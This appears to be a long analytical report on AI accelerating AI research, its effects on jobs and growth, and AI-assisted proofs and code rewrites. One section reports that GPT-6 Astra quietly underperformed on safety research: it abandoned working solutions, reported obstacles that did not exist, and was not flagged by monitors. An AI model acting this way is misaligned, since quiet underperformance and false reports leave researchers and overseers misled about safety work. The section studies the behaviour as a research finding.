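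People still supply most of the ideas. The researchers OpenAI interviewed attributed all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people. Some of those who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6.2 Astra had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea, but the idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

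### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic uses Epoch AI's six-level scale to measure how much control AI has over its AI research and development. At the fourth level, AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close direction. At the fifth, it leads, completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the sixth, nobody needs to be involved. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records to estimate that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the collaborating level or above, and none was fully autonomous.

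The 26% is not a success rate, since a company could score highly on Anthropic's index even if its agents often needed correcting. OpenAI's 46% is likewise not a share of all research. The rapid rise since February is more informative than the comparison between the two companies, assuming Anthropic classified the records the same way each time.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. As Claude wrote more, human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

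Google DeepMind has published less about its researchers' daily work, but it has described specific improvements that AI found. In 2025 it reported results from AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests select the best. AlphaEvolve made one important part of the code for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. It also simplified a circuit for one of Google's AI chips and found a better way to schedule jobs, which recovered about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

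OpenAI has reported larger savings, with GPT-5.6 Sol helping to cut the total cost of serving the company's models by 20%, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. These cases show AI improving the systems that build and run AI, but the companies chose which successes to report. The cases don't show how often agents find nothing, or what engineers would have found in the same time.

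### Why completed tasks overstate the speed of progress

AlphaEvolve's results illustrate the problem. Code that runs 23% faster takes 19% less time, so if this saved only 1% of training time, that part can have made up only about 5% of the total. Research faces the same limit as an economy with bottleneck tasks. If AI did 46% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would speed up by at most 1 / (1 − 0.46), or about 1.9 times. If people have to check what the AI does, the limit is lower:

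| Share of work automated | Limit with no checking | Limit if checking takes a fifth as long as doing the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 46% | 1.9 times | 1.6 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 2.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.6 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 4.8 times |

With that much checking, research could go at most five times as fast, however much of it AI did. The 46% also covers only tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to give to agents. If such tasks took up half of researchers' time and agents completed 46% of them, AI would be doing 23% of the work, and research could go at most 1.3 times as fast.

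This arithmetic assumes that a project always needs the same mix of work. Researchers can do better than that by changing how they work, for example by writing more code and testing more ideas when code becomes cheap. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR giving a personal view, estimated how much this could matter at Anthropic, where staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, where extra code can partly make up for other work:

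gain in a researcher's output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times

With a fixed mix of work, the limit would have been two. Kwa finds that the answer stays close to 2.8 across a wide range of assumptions about how easily code can substitute for other work. If code substitutes poorly, the eightfold increase implies that AI saved a huge amount of coding time, which researchers could spend on other work.

The eightfold figure is less reliable. In METR's early trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code for a task when they could use AI, though that estimate is very uncertain. Dividing eight by 1.8 leaves a 4.4-fold rise in useful code. Staff may also write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as one that diagrams every dependency in a project. Kwa estimates an overall gain of about 2.5 times, but some colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis.

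Progress speeds up less than a researcher's output does, because research also needs chips for experiments. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of progress is proportional to researchers' output raised to the power of 0.55 if compute stays the same. A 2.5-fold gain in output would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast (2.5^0.55).

### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

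From August to October 2026, METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 people there. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3.

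The main measurement comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes scores for models it had not released. Since October 2025, those scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

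Anthropic's staff believe AI helps them far more than this. Those using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which by Greenblatt's formula implies that researchers were 2.7 times as productive. That is close to Kwa's estimate and less than a quarter of what the staff reported. The lower number is easier to trust, because developers in METR's first trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, and METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, had already warned that such surveys rarely get well-calibrated answers.

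METR's estimate deserves more weight than the companies' own counts of tasks and code, since it measures how fast the models improve and comes from outsiders with unusual access. It also surprised many of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors.)

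Outsiders cannot fully check the result because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The company has also been more cautious in public than in private. In August it told the public that AI had not yet doubled its speed. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below a doubling and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher.

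OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. According to iXBT, OpenAI's leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch index. That is 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for the field since late 2024. The comparison is rough, and most of the period came before the recent surge in agent use, but it is a reason not to assume that every company has doubled its speed.

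### Clark's forecast and the case against it

In May 2026 Clark gave a better than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement. He argues that AI research is mostly engineering. Occasionally somebody has a new idea, such as the transformer, but most progress comes from scaling up a system that works, finding what breaks and fixing it. Models can already do much of this engineering, and they can also manage teams of other models. Clark thinks they could therefore advance the field without original ideas, though more slowly than with them. He expects the first demonstration to be on a small model, because leading models cost far more and depend on the work of many very capable people.

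A sceptic can accept most of these facts and still reject the forecast, because the tests cover the parts of research that are easiest to score, and the hard part may be choosing what to try. OpenAI's records support this, since high-level planning makes up only a tiny fraction of what its agents write, and its researchers still think they have better judgement than the agents about which ideas are promising. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. If people keep doing the last 10% of the work, research can speed up greatly without being fully automated.

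Clark himself sees some evidence against machine creativity. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, startled experts with a move that no human would have chosen, and ten years later people still cited that move because nothing more impressive had replaced it. Since May, AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, which makes this evidence much weaker. But a proof is either right or wrong, whereas a research direction may take months and a great many chips to evaluate.

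In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd concluded in spring 2026 that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. That was reasonable given the public evidence at the time, but after METR's assessment it is hard to defend for Anthropic. Complete automation of AI research by the end of 2028 remains much less certain, because a company can double its speed while people still make all the important decisions. One of the OpenAI researchers who said their judgement was better than the models' had no confidence that this advantage would last.

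### A model that quietly did worse on safety research

Companies can delegate research to AI only if they can trust the results. In August 2026 OpenAI's staff noticed that when GPT-6 Astra worked on safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. One researcher using it to study sabotage by AI models made no progress for days until switching to another model.

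OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation. One version in each pair looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed almost no difference.

Leaving out open refusals reduced the gap only from 6 percentage points to 5, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. When OpenAI also left out every attempt in which Astra's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt, the gap shrank to 0.75 points. Telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI therefore thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation, and it found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research.

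The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. One automatic grader used in that training sometimes rated quietly doing less work above refusing the job or finishing it. OpenAI could not establish that this grader caused the increase.

In everyday use, Astra explicitly decided to hold back help without telling the user in only 0.25% of safety tasks and 0.11% of capabilities tasks. But Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that most of the suspicious sessions staff had noticed contained no obvious decision of this kind, and that OpenAI's monitors did not flag them. An agent that fails openly wastes some of a researcher's time, but one that fails quietly can convince the researcher that a good idea doesn't work. If this happens mostly in safety research, safety will fall behind as everything else speeds up.

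More checking would help, but checking is what limits the speed-up in the table above. There is already little checking relative to the amount of work agents do. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and its automatic system for reviewing their past work sent only about 50 cases a week to people.

### The figure that would show the loop closing

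The amount of code, the number of agents and the dollar totals can all keep rising without progress speeding up. The most useful published figure is from METR, which found that Anthropic's capability scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before. The figure covers unreleased models, which are the ones doing the research, and METR checked that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup.

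A single doubling of the yearly gain does not show that each improvement in AI is speeding up the next. If AI made researchers more productive once and then stopped getting more helpful, scores that used to rise by 14 points a year might rise by 28 points every year from then on. If each improvement were speeding up the next, the yearly gain might go from 28 points to 40 and then 60, with staff and compute growing no faster than before. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress within the next 12 months, though it was not confident. Repeating the measurement in late 2027, at several companies and with the evidence published, would be a much better test than any success rate on delegated tasks.

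## What deployed AI has done to firms, jobs and growth

Outside the AI companies, many people now use AI at work, and some firms get much more of certain kinds of work done with it. The effect on national output is still hard to detect. Most of the evidence comes from firms and workers who chose whether to use AI, so users may have differed from non-users to begin with.

### Which tasks people hand over

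In 2025, 40% of US employees reported using AI at work, up from 20% two years earlier, according to Anthropic. Much of this use falls well short of handing a task over to AI. Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, sorts samples of conversations by the job tasks they resemble. Anthropic (2026) found in February that for about 49% of jobs, at least a quarter of the tasks had appeared in its data. That figure had barely changed in three months. It is also a poor measure of how many workers in those jobs use Claude, since a task counts even if only a few people have used Claude for it.

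Businesses delegate the most work through the API, which lets them build Claude into their own software. They use Claude to answer billing questions, research sales leads and monitor markets, often without discussing the results with it. But the automated share of API use fell sharply between November and February, so more use does not always mean less human involvement.

The product people use also affects how much they delegate. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that a typical chat that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical session in Claude Code, its coding agent, takes one prompt to do the same. Even in Claude Code, people usually decided what to do and Claude decided how to do it, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions. In chat, people took about 1.5 times as many turns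 on tasks from the best-paid third of jobs as on those from the worst-paid third.

These records cover only the conversation, so they leave out any later work, such as the hour someone may spend rewriting a blog post they got from a single prompt. Computing jobs also account for roughly 30% of Claude's use but only 4% of US employment, so the index is a poor guide to the average job.

### Revenue against the wage bill

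Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 47% from the previous quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter*. At those quarterly rates, annual revenue would be about $68 billion for Anthropic and about $95 billion for the two companies combined.

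The Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts US investment in data centres and the equipment inside them at $840 billion a year, or about 2.5% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $34 trillion. If employees' pay and benefits are roughly half of GDP, the US wage bill is about $17 trillion, and the two companies' revenue equals 0.6% of it. This figure overstates their share, because they sell worldwide and some customers use AI only for personal purposes.

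But revenue measures what customers pay for AI, which may be far less than they would pay people for the same work. If AI cost a tenth as much as a person, $95 billion would buy work worth $950 billion in wages, or nearly 6% of US pay. Some of this would be work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

Anthropic would run out of chips before its revenue matched the whole US wage bill, which would take about three and a half years at 47% growth a quarter. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that customers already want more computing than the company can supply, and that it has committed to spend about $447.5 billion on computing before December 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year. In the third quarter, Anthropic brought in $1.71 of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure. At that ratio, its commitments would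 support revenue of about $180 billion a year, or 1% of the US wage bill. Revenue could go higher if Anthropic signs more contracts or if the ratio, which has risen about 2.5-fold in a year, keeps rising.

The sums are already much closer in programming. US companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on programmers, according to IT:U's *AI Writes Nearly One-Third of New Software Code*. Software is the best place to look for evidence of whether AI is changing how much firms produce.

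### From lines of code to finished software

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company asked its developers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for others to review). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3, which met the target.

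Other things besides AI use changed over those months, so he and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. This difference-in-differences design reduced the estimated gain from 2.09 times to 1.46 times. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the gain came later, as the developer used it more.

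Even the smaller figure may be too high, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and those with more code to write may use it more for that reason. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who have not yet started, give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with experience.

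The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from 19%. Developers did not have to undo their changes more often, but code that works today could still be hard to maintain later. The company put no limit on spending on AI tools, so most firms should expect smaller gains.

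In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied later stages of the work, closer to the customer, using records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was equally active in the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users today may be using AI privately. The table gives the combined effect of tools that complete code, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

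| What they counted | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

People may adopt a tool just as they begin a busy project, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. Demirer and colleagues therefore required both members of each pair to be active on the adoption date. As a check, they also ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. Anything else that raised activity from one year to the next could still distort the results. Counting releases could also understate the gain if each release now contains more.

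The study's evidence from app stores suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. The number of new apps rose in three of the four marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may be bad, or users may need longer to find them. The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. In the worked model of bottleneck tasks, making half of all tasks free at that elasticity raises output by 26% if workers keep doing the same tasks. If they all move to the remaining tasks, output rises to 2.5 times its original level. A firm that buys AI without changing anyone's job may therefore get only a small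 part of the possible gain.

### Fewer jobs for young workers

Interviews with businesses support this. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising people's roles. Head Topics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており* (2026), a Japanese news report, states that automation had led to job losses at only two of the companies, but about two-thirds had reduced hiring because of AI, and ten had increased it. These companies were paying customers talking to their supplier, so they are not a random sample of employers.

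*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to compare employment in jobs that AI can affect a great deal, such as software development and customer service, with employment in less exposed jobs. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the exposed jobs fell by 16% relative to the less exposed ones. Among experienced workers, employment in the exposed jobs stayed stable.

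They also adjusted for shocks to each firm. If high interest rates make a firm cut every type of job by the same percentage, the comparison between jobs within that firm doesn't change. The result held when they left out technology companies or jobs that people can do remotely. Adjusting for firm shocks cannot remove a shock that affects one occupation across all firms, such as a correction after years of hiring too many programmers.

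The gap has since widened. Exame's *Mercado de trabalho sente efeito da IA primeiro entre jovens* (2026) reports that an August revision of the study put it at 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026. This was mostly because firms hired fewer young people, and layoffs increased little. The researchers do not regard this as proof that AI is the cause, and they found no sign of widespread displacement across the economy.

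A 19% gap among young workers is small relative to total employment. If people aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of US jobs, and two-fifths of those jobs are highly exposed, the missing jobs come to 0.08 × 0.4 × 0.19, or about 0.6% of all US jobs.

Chandar and Bouke Klein Teeselink found a similar pattern in 41 countries. Kishan (2026) reports in *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* that firms adopting AI increased senior employment by 6.7% over five years, while junior employment fell by 3%. Growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI, which could explain the rise in senior jobs, but growth alone doesn't easily explain the fall in junior jobs.

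Statistics Canada, by contrast, found no broad evidence in labour surveys from 2006 to August 2026 that AI had reduced hiring or increased job losses, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Since 2022, the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 had fallen from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in the jobs that AI seemed most likely to replace. The hiring rate in coding jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, though it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021. Tariffs and sharp changes in immigration also affected Canada's young workers during this period.

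These results don't directly contradict the American ones, because the Canadian study covers a wider age range and measures the pace of hiring, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure how many people have jobs. Still, young Canadians had more trouble getting hired even in jobs where AI could do little of the work, which is a good reason not to attribute the whole American gap to AI.

SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 US workers by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. Only about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement. People may not know why they lost a job, and they can't report missing out on one that an employer never advertised. The American evidence therefore fits AI slowing the hiring of juniors much better than AI replacing existing staff.

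### Productivity and the data-centre boom

A real productivity gain in software could still be hard to detect in national figures. Computing occupations hold about 4% of US jobs. If they pay nearly twice the average, they account for about 7% of wages, or 3.5% of GDP. If their output rose by 30%, as releases did, GDP would rise by about 1%. Spread over three years, that is 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, which quarterly swings and later revisions could easily hide. If output rose by 180%, as commits did, GDP would rise by about 6%, which would be much easier to detect.

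Furman thinks AI has begun to raise US productivity, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". The effect of building data centres is easier to estimate. Furman used FRB/US, a model of the US economy with 284 equations that the Federal Reserve's staff use for forecasting. He compared the actual economy with one in which spending on data centres and their equipment had stayed on its 2015 to 2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was above the trend by 1.3% of GDP, but he assumes that the US imported three-quarters of it:

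added domestic production ≈ 1.3% × 0.25 ≈ 0.3% of GDP

The full model, which allows for higher interest rates and other responses, also gives about 0.3%. Including the stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and leads them to spend more, doubles the effect to about 0.6%. These estimates come from one model and exclude any productivity gain from using AI. Furman notes that the true import share may be higher, which would make the effect smaller.

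A year earlier, Furman had calculated that US growth in the first half of 2025 would have been only 0.1% a year without investment in data centres and information technology (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). The newer estimate is a better guide to the boom's effect, because the earlier calculation removed the investment and left everything else unchanged. When a company imports $100 of chips, investment rises by $100 but the imports are subtracted, so GDP doesn't change. Without the boom, some of the builders and money would also have been used elsewhere.

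Building a data centre creates demand for construction workers and equipment, which raises GDP while the spending lasts. It keeps raising growth only if spending keeps increasing. If spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP, GDP in Furman's model is only 0.45% higher at the end of 2028 than it would otherwise have been. If the building stops and the gains in AI stocks vanish, growth falls by about half a percentage point the next year. Automation instead increases how much the economy can produce with the same workers. This gain lasts after construction ends, as long as data centre owners replace worn-out chips, and it grows as more tasks are automated.

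The investment could later produce the automation. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection that the build-out will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. At the earlier figure of $74,000 in 2026 hardware per copy of the 10^30 FLOP model, that would pay for about 140 million copies, nearly as many as there are US workers. Many of the chips would wear out before 2032, and companies would need some for training. But the planned spending is large enough that weak models could limit automation more than a shortage of data centres would.

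Customers are not yet covering the cost. The above-trend spending is about $440 billion a year, compared with about $95 billion in revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI. Other companies also earn money from AI, but investors are still paying for much of the spending in the hope of future income. In the economic models of self-sustaining growth, the output of AI workers would pay for the next chips.

### Slow adoption or inadequate models

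The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did. It takes time to invent better models, turn them into useful products and change how organisations work, and inventing models faster does little to speed up the organisational change. When factories first bought electric motors, many owners put one where the steam engine had been. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. According to Inference Magazine, the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of horsepower in the US until 1920.

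On this view, hospitals, courts and regulators would also have to change before a 10^30 FLOP model could have its full effect. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, partly because people will demand evidence that the system is safe.

The opposing view is that adoption is already fast and the models are not yet good enough. Businesses can access a new model from computers they already own, without rebuilding a factory. A model that could do a whole job could also do much of the reorganising needed to adopt it, such as connecting old databases and writing down procedures. Inference Magazine expects most difficulties with deployment to shrink as models handle longer tasks. On this view, the small effect on GDP is unsurprising, because the best agent in the July tests produced acceptable work on only 16% of freelance projects.

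The software studies partly support both sides. A study by He and colleagues found that developers' output was 1.5 times its earlier level three months after they adopted AI, and twice its earlier level after nine months, a much faster gain than electrification brought. But adoption raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022 and by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% estimate was not clearly different from zero. Large organisations have a lot of old software, so they may gain less. Demirer and colleagues found that gains followed the launch of major new models, which suggests that the models' ability matters as well as users' experience.

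He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of better models from that of greater experience, but could not. As a check, they pretended that a new model had come out in August 2025. The fake launch appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

A better test would compare old firms with new ones built around AI. If old habits and software are the main obstacle, the new firms should already be taking customers from the old ones while employing far fewer people. If the main obstacle is the models' limitations, the new firms should still need almost as many staff.

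Anthropic is an unusual example of such a firm. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. The company's headcount also grew by about 170% in a year. Revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million, but that reflects soaring demand for its models as well as any saving in labour.

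Slow diffusion seems most likely where laws or old systems hold back adoption, and least likely for remote work at new firms. A more capable model could take over the checking that now limits software teams, but it would still need legal permission to practise medicine. Today's small effect on GDP is weak evidence about the effect of a model that could do a whole remote job, because no such model has yet been available to adopt.

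### What would change first if AI replaced workers

Employers usually stop hiring before they dismiss people. If a fifth of a department's staff leave each year, its manager can shrink it by a fifth in a year without layoffs. The earliest sign of AI replacing workers would therefore be a fall in hiring at every level of experience in jobs exposed to AI, but in the American data so far, hiring for these jobs has fallen only among young workers.

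Employment in those jobs would then fall while the amount of work done held steady or grew. This would distinguish the change from an ordinary recession, in which output falls too. Call centres, for example, would answer as many calls with fewer people, and their spending on AI would rise relative to their wage bill. Firms that competed for customers would probably cut prices, while others would make higher profits.

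National GDP could be one of the last figures to change. Suppose industries that employ 10% of workers cut their staff by a fifth in a year and produce as much as before. The economy then needs 2% fewer workers for the same output, so productivity rises by about 2%. If none of the laid-off workers find other jobs, GDP does not grow and unemployment rises by about two percentage points. GDP rises by about 2% only once they find equally productive work.

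The labour share would fall sooner. The US share is already at its lowest since records began in 1947, according to Khurana's (2026) opinion column *AI Needs to Help Young Workers*, but it had been drifting down since about 2000, long before ChatGPT. If AI had eliminated 0.6% of jobs at average pay and nothing else had changed, a labour share of 60% would have fallen by less than 0.4 percentage points. A drop of several points within two or three years, greatest in the industries that spent most on AI, would be much stronger evidence that AI was replacing workers.

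## Case reports from mathematics, software and science

AI could transform the world even if most people kept their jobs. Researchers and engineers are a small part of the workforce, but much of the world's technology began with their ideas. If AI found good ideas much faster than people do, new medicines, materials and machines might arrive sooner. In 2026 language models began to solve famous research problems, nearly all of them in mathematics and computer science.

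### Proofs

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where a particular function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude in about six weeks. Alpöge chose which avenues to explore, while Claude proposed and developed arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He does not yet understand the whole proof, and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", in a note quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

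The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics, so nobody could read all of it. A small program called a kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms of logic, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Programmers have written kernels in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Two independent checkers accepted the proof, one in about 28 minutes and the other in about 3, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). People also had to confirm that Alpöge had proved the right statement and had not added any assumptions. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the day after he announced it.

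Some optimisation problems are too hard to solve exactly, so programmers settle for approximate answers. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that for many of these problems, no fast method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations, under the usual assumption that P does not equal NP. An unreleased OpenAI model proved the conjecture, and a Lean version confirms the proof. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She found that the model had invented a completely new construction, but that the paper was too badly written to read without AI help.

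OpenAI published that proof in October along with hundreds of others, including one for a faster way to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). For two n-by-n matrices, the new method takes about n^2.25 operations, compared with about n^2.37 for the best earlier one. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that outside researchers have since proved again that the faster method works, and that in November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower exponent.

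Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, so this sounds immediately useful. But the exponent describes only how the work grows as matrices get larger, and leaves out a constant factor c:

operations ≈ c × n^2.25

For n = 10,000, the method taught in schools takes about 10^12 multiplications and n^2.25 is 10^9, so the new method is faster at that size only if c is below about 1,000. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), nobody had yet found a case where it was faster in practice.

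In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. The method uses no random choices and takes time proportional to the size of the network. The problem had been open for decades. Aaronson's later blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers verified the ideas themselves, and simplified and clarified them.

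### Rewritten programs

Software engineers often want to move an old program to a better programming language but can't spare the years it would take. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. Claude converted about 535,000 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work and put the AI bill at about $120,000, according to Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). The engineer estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. This is a guess, since nobody attempted the rewrite that way, but the saving would still be substantial unless the guess is wrong by a large factor.

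Bun's rewrite averaged nearly 49,000 lines a day. A careful reviewer who reads 4,000 lines a day would need more than six months of working days to read it all. A supervisor who has to keep up with that pace must rely mostly on automatic tests. Rewrites suit such tests unusually well because the old program still exists, so engineers can give both versions the same input and compare the outputs.

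A rewrite also reproduces something people had already invented. These projects are strong evidence that AI can cut the cost of a large, well-specified engineering job, but much weaker evidence that it can work out what to build.

### The cost of a wrong answer

In all of these cases, somebody could check the answer without a physical experiment, and usually for far less than it cost to find. This makes a low success rate tolerable:

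cost per correct answer = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / share of attempts that succeed

OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced 372 families of results, a success rate of roughly 9%. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. If the failures took as long, each success took about 32 hours of computing, which is still very cheap to buy. But if checking each answer had required a $10,000 experiment, the experiments alone would have cost about $108,000 per success.

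Even in mathematics, results are harder to check without a Lean version. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof. A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and colleagues found that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

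Success at problems whose answers are easy to check may not carry over to other work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The low scores on complete freelance projects are consistent with this. However, the successes in mathematics make it hard to argue that language models can only repeat ideas from their training data.

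### Failures that nobody reports

A company can publish its best result without disclosing its failures. OpenAI deserves credit for stating how many problems it tried, but it did not publish the prompts or computing time for each one. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, would treat the claim that one agent solved a problem from one prompt as unverified until others can repeat it with the same model. His doubt is about how much help the model had, so it doesn't affect proofs that Lean has checked.

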